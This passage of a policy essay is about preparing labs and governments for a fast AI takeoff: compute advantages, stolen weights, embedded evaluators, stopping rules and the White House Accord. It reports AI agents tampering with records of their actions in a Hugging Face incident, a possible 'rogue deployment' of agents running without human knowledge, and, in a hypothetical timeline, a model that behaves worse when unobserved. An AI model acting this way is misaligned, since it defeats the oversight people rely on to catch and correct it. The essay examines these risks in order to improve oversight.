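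In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the US could give up some of its lead for safety and still have the means to match China's pace, because its more important advantage is in chips. He estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, so it could run about nine times as many copies of an equally good model. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast with equally capable AI.

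This advantage in chips depends on export controls and on American companies using their chips well. China could combine its chips in one project while American chips stayed divided among competing companies. The advantage also wouldn't help much if China reached superintelligence first and a short lead proved decisive. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's answer to China includes support for three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. They would tighten controls on chip exports, which would make an American slowdown safer.

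Rivalry between American companies is a separate problem. According to Häggström, Amodei won't adopt the 60- to 90-day wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. A law requiring every American lab to wait equally long would largely remove this disagreement.

It wouldn't resolve Lifland's disagreement with Amodei. Lifland thinks researchers need many years, not just one or two, to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence. No one estimates that the US lead is nearly that long, so on his view the US needs an agreement with China. Governments have made only a small start on one. Amodei welcomes the steps the White House has taken towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline wouldn't limit how fast either country develops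 AI.

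## What must be ready before a fast takeoff begins

A ten-week takeoff would be over before most organisations could finish preparing for it. METR needed eleven weeks just to assess how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Governments can sometimes act faster. In June, President Trump signed an order for a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced AI models, and officials met the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. But that still took one to two months, and the main AI companies hadn't yet seen the details.

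GovAI therefore argues that governments must prepare in advance and put the preparations into effect as evidence comes in. The same goes for labs. How early each measure has to start depends on how long it takes:

| Measure | Who has to act | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Run existing monitors on all internal tests | Lab | Up to five weeks at OpenAI, after the Hugging Face break-in |
| Write and rehearse a rule for stopping a training run | Lab's leaders and board | Perhaps a few weeks |
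| Set up voluntary government reviews of new models | Government and labs | One to two months |
| Complete a first deep outside assessment | Lab and evaluator | 11 weeks at Anthropic |
| Protect research methods from theft by a state | Lab, probably with government help | 6 to 12 months, on Christiano's longer estimate |
| Move the most important work to isolated networks | Lab | Probably more than one to two years, in Anthropic's view |
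| Pass legal limits on how governments use AI | Legislators | Possibly years, according to GovAI |

Even getting monitors ready would take five weeks, which is half of a ten-week takeoff. Labs have to start the slowest measures first, although those are also the easiest to put off.

### Stolen models

Slowing down makes people safer only if nobody else can carry on with the same AI. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without repeating the training if they have enough chips. In his interview with Patel, Christiano worried that a lab might build a very powerful AI, hold it back for safety reasons, and then have it leaked or stolen. The lab would have given up its own progress, and others could still use the AI.

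Suppose AI has made a lab's research ten times faster, and the lab then finds a fault and stops for two months. During the pause, a rival still working at the old pace makes two months of progress, but one that has stolen the lab's model weights could make up to as much progress as 20 months of work at the old pace.

The thief would need a lot of chips to do that. Parrack estimated that a leading American lab could do research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one with equally capable AI. At that rate, a Chinese thief would make about ten and a half months of progress instead of 20, which is still more than the American labs' lead of about six months. A board that knew about the theft would find it very hard to vote for a pause.

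A thief who gets only the research methods still has to train a model with them, which takes months. The weights therefore matter most in a ten-week takeoff, but the methods matter nearly as much in one lasting a year. The methods are also harder to protect. Weights fill a very large file, so a lab can make them hard to steal by limiting how much data leaves its network, but a researcher can take an idea to a new job without copying anything.

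The security a lab needs depends on who might try to steal its model. Criminals are much easier to stop than an intelligence service that has made the theft a priority, and AI capable of a takeoff would be worth an intelligence service's effort. Christiano says security at the frontier labs isn't strong enough. Anthropic doesn't promise to stop most state-backed thieves, and Google requires strong protection only once AI has substantially sped up AI research. Under a rule like Google's, much of the security work might not start until the takeoff does.

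A lab also has to prevent its own models from escaping. According to GovAI, roughly 1,200 agents were involved in the Hugging Face incident, and they tried to tamper with records of their actions. GovAI recommends isolated networks for some tests and some uses of automated researchers, because isolation makes both theft and escape harder.

### Evaluators inside the lab

Tight security makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether a takeoff has begun. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model could also tamper with its successor long before any release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such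 as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an evaluator can't learn these from the model alone. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument about timing is hard to dispute.

The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September work inside the company and can see much more. Their job is to check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

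Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun this work, and that Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do.

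METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human knowing.

Anthropic's August risk report shows that insiders can learn things the public can't. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic's threshold for automated research was a doubled pace, so the public wording made the company look further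 from the threshold than the private evidence did.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them. METR may disclose that Anthropic had something removed and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. That helps protect the public, but a government deciding within days whether to intervene would need the evidence itself. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it. In a fast takeoff a subpoena could easily arrive too late, so it would be better to settle beforehand which officials may see the unredacted evidence.

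Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. GovAI makes the same comparison and adds inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear power plants. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and Gyges is right that Anthropic could end METR's access. His criticism is less convincing as a reason to think the arrangement is useless, because METR has since published a higher estimate of Anthropic's acceleration than the company's own. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December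 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

Evaluators need the right tests as well as access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, warns that evaluators who test only a model can miss what the software around it adds, EconoTimes reports. With better software, a weaker model could outperform a stronger one. This matters for a takeoff that lasts only weeks, because the gains would have to come largely from better tools and further training of existing models.

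Outside testing also carries risks, because companies that test Claude's hacking skills work with versions that have weaker safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* sets out security practices these partners must follow when they use their own testing systems.

### Who may stop a run

If AI progress speeds up tenfold, about as much will happen during a week spent debating whether to stop a training run as used to happen in ten weeks. A lab can have most of that debate in advance by deciding who may stop a run, what evidence is enough to stop it, who then tells the government, and what happens to the chips.

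The hardest part of a rule for stopping work is defining what evidence should trigger it. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most aren't known to have caused harm. A lab that stopped work for every such incident would get little done, and its staff would soon learn to ignore the rule.

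OpenAI's 30-minute rule deals with this by applying only to the most severe alerts. It also makes the people who want to continue responsible for justifying that quickly. Anthropic's and Google's policies are much less specific about what to do in the first hour.

For a stopping rule to work, the evidence also has to reach the person who can act on it. That didn't happen at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

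A lab can inform a government more easily if it already knows what to report. GovAI finds that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI used for research inside a company or don't specify what to measure. It suggests standard figures, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of algorithmic progress. An official who received these figures every month would recognise a sudden change much sooner than one who first saw them in an emergency.

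Reserving chips for safety research is difficult because chips become most valuable to capability researchers just when safety researchers need them most. The best-known promise to do so came from OpenAI, which in 2023 pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for that research less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received its promised share.

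More chips may also speed up safety research less than a lab expects. If people still have to do 30% of the work, as in the earlier example, no number of chips can make it more than about 3.3 times faster, and the lab in that example had already made it about 3 times faster. Moving chips to safety would then help mainly by slowing capability research. To speed up safety research much further, the lab would need more people who could interpret the results, and it couldn't hire and train them in ten weeks.

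### What the White House Accord asks for

The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

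1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

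The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The outside auditor is an improvement, since labs differ in how much they let outsiders see. But the four layers extend only to the board, and none requires a company to warn the government. A board committee that met every three months might not meet at all during a ten-week takeoff. The government has another source of information. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the government signed agreements in May to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

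### What the AI pioneers ask for

The day before the accord, GovAI published its paper on automated AI research, which news reports treated as a warning from AI's pioneers. The authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, and senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They don't claim that an intelligence explosion is certain, but they say governments aren't ready for one. They ask governments to do three things urgently:

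- **See what is happening.** Companies would report standard figures on automated research, and governments would consider placing auditors inside some of them.
- **Be able to steer it.** Governments would prepare limits on the pace of progress and tools to verify agreements. They would also work with data centres on ways to pause particular AI research jobs.
- **Prepare to adapt.** Governments would write emergency plans for events such as mass job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI, and rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games.

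The paper also warns that a government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except a favourite. This is another reason to write the rules early, when legislators have time to add safeguards and don't yet know which company the rules would help.

Some defences can't speed up as much as the threats they are meant to stop. AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, and people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. A country would need the factories and supplies before the takeoff. In computer security, AI can speed up attack and defence more evenly, so more of the defensive work could wait for better AI.

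Forethought asks more generally which problems people can leave to superintelligent AI, assuming the AI does what they want. Its list of "grand challenges" includes new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorship, the rights of digital beings, and the ownership of resources in space. The paper argues that people can't postpone a problem if it arrives before the AI that could solve it, or if the chance to solve it disappears early. They also need to deal in advance with anything that affects when and how people get to use such AI.

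By that test, detailed rules for mining asteroids could probably wait, as long as nobody claims the asteroids first. Preventing a small group from seizing power is urgent, because that group would then decide what anyone else could ask the AI to do. Legal limits on a government's use of AI are urgent for the same reason, and they are among the slowest measures to put in place.

### An illustration of a ten-week takeoff

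GovAI calculates that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance at ten times its present pace within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The takeoff in the following hypothetical example is much faster than that. Two labs each have AI that has just matched human researchers. For the first two weeks, their research runs at five times the old pace. If nobody intervenes, the pace then doubles every two weeks, mostly through further training and better tools for existing models.

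Both labs want to be careful, but only one has prepared. It has secured its weights, hosts evaluators and has trained extra safety researchers. It also has a written rule that if research runs at more than four times the old pace for two weeks, the lab stops capability research and tells the government within a day.

| Weeks | Lab without the measures | Lab with the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Research runs at 5 times the old pace. Staff are pleased, but nobody is responsible for measuring it. | Research also runs at 5 times the old pace. Staff and evaluators measure it and agree that it has passed the limit. |
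| 3–4 | 10 times. A researcher reports that a model seems to be hiding something, and managers arrange a meeting. | The lab stops capability research, tells the government and moves the chips to safety work. Evaluators confirm that it has stopped. |
| 5–6 | 20 times. The lab invites outside evaluators and starts negotiating what they may see and publish. | Researchers find that the newest model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is watching, and they begin to correct it. Officials see the unredacted evidence. |
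| 7–8 | 40 times. Leaders want to stop, but learn that somebody has copied the weights. They decide to continue. | After further tests, the lab restarts research at twice the old pace, with the evaluators still watching. |
| 9–10 | 80 times. The AI is far beyond its developers, who can no longer follow its work. An 11-week outside assessment couldn't finish before week 17. | Research continues at twice the old pace. The lab can still stop again. |
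| **Total progress at the old pace** | **About six years** | **About four months** |

The prepared lab hasn't solved alignment, and it might well find a fault it couldn't correct in four weeks. Its pause would also do much less good if a rival had equally capable AI and no similar rule.

The result also depends heavily on how quickly the lab can measure its own pace. Even with a year of data, METR couldn't measure Anthropic's acceleration precisely. A fivefold speed-up should be easier to recognise than a doubling, but two weeks is very little time to confirm it. If the prepared lab needed six weeks instead of two, it would make about 16 months of progress before it stopped, rather than ten weeks' worth.
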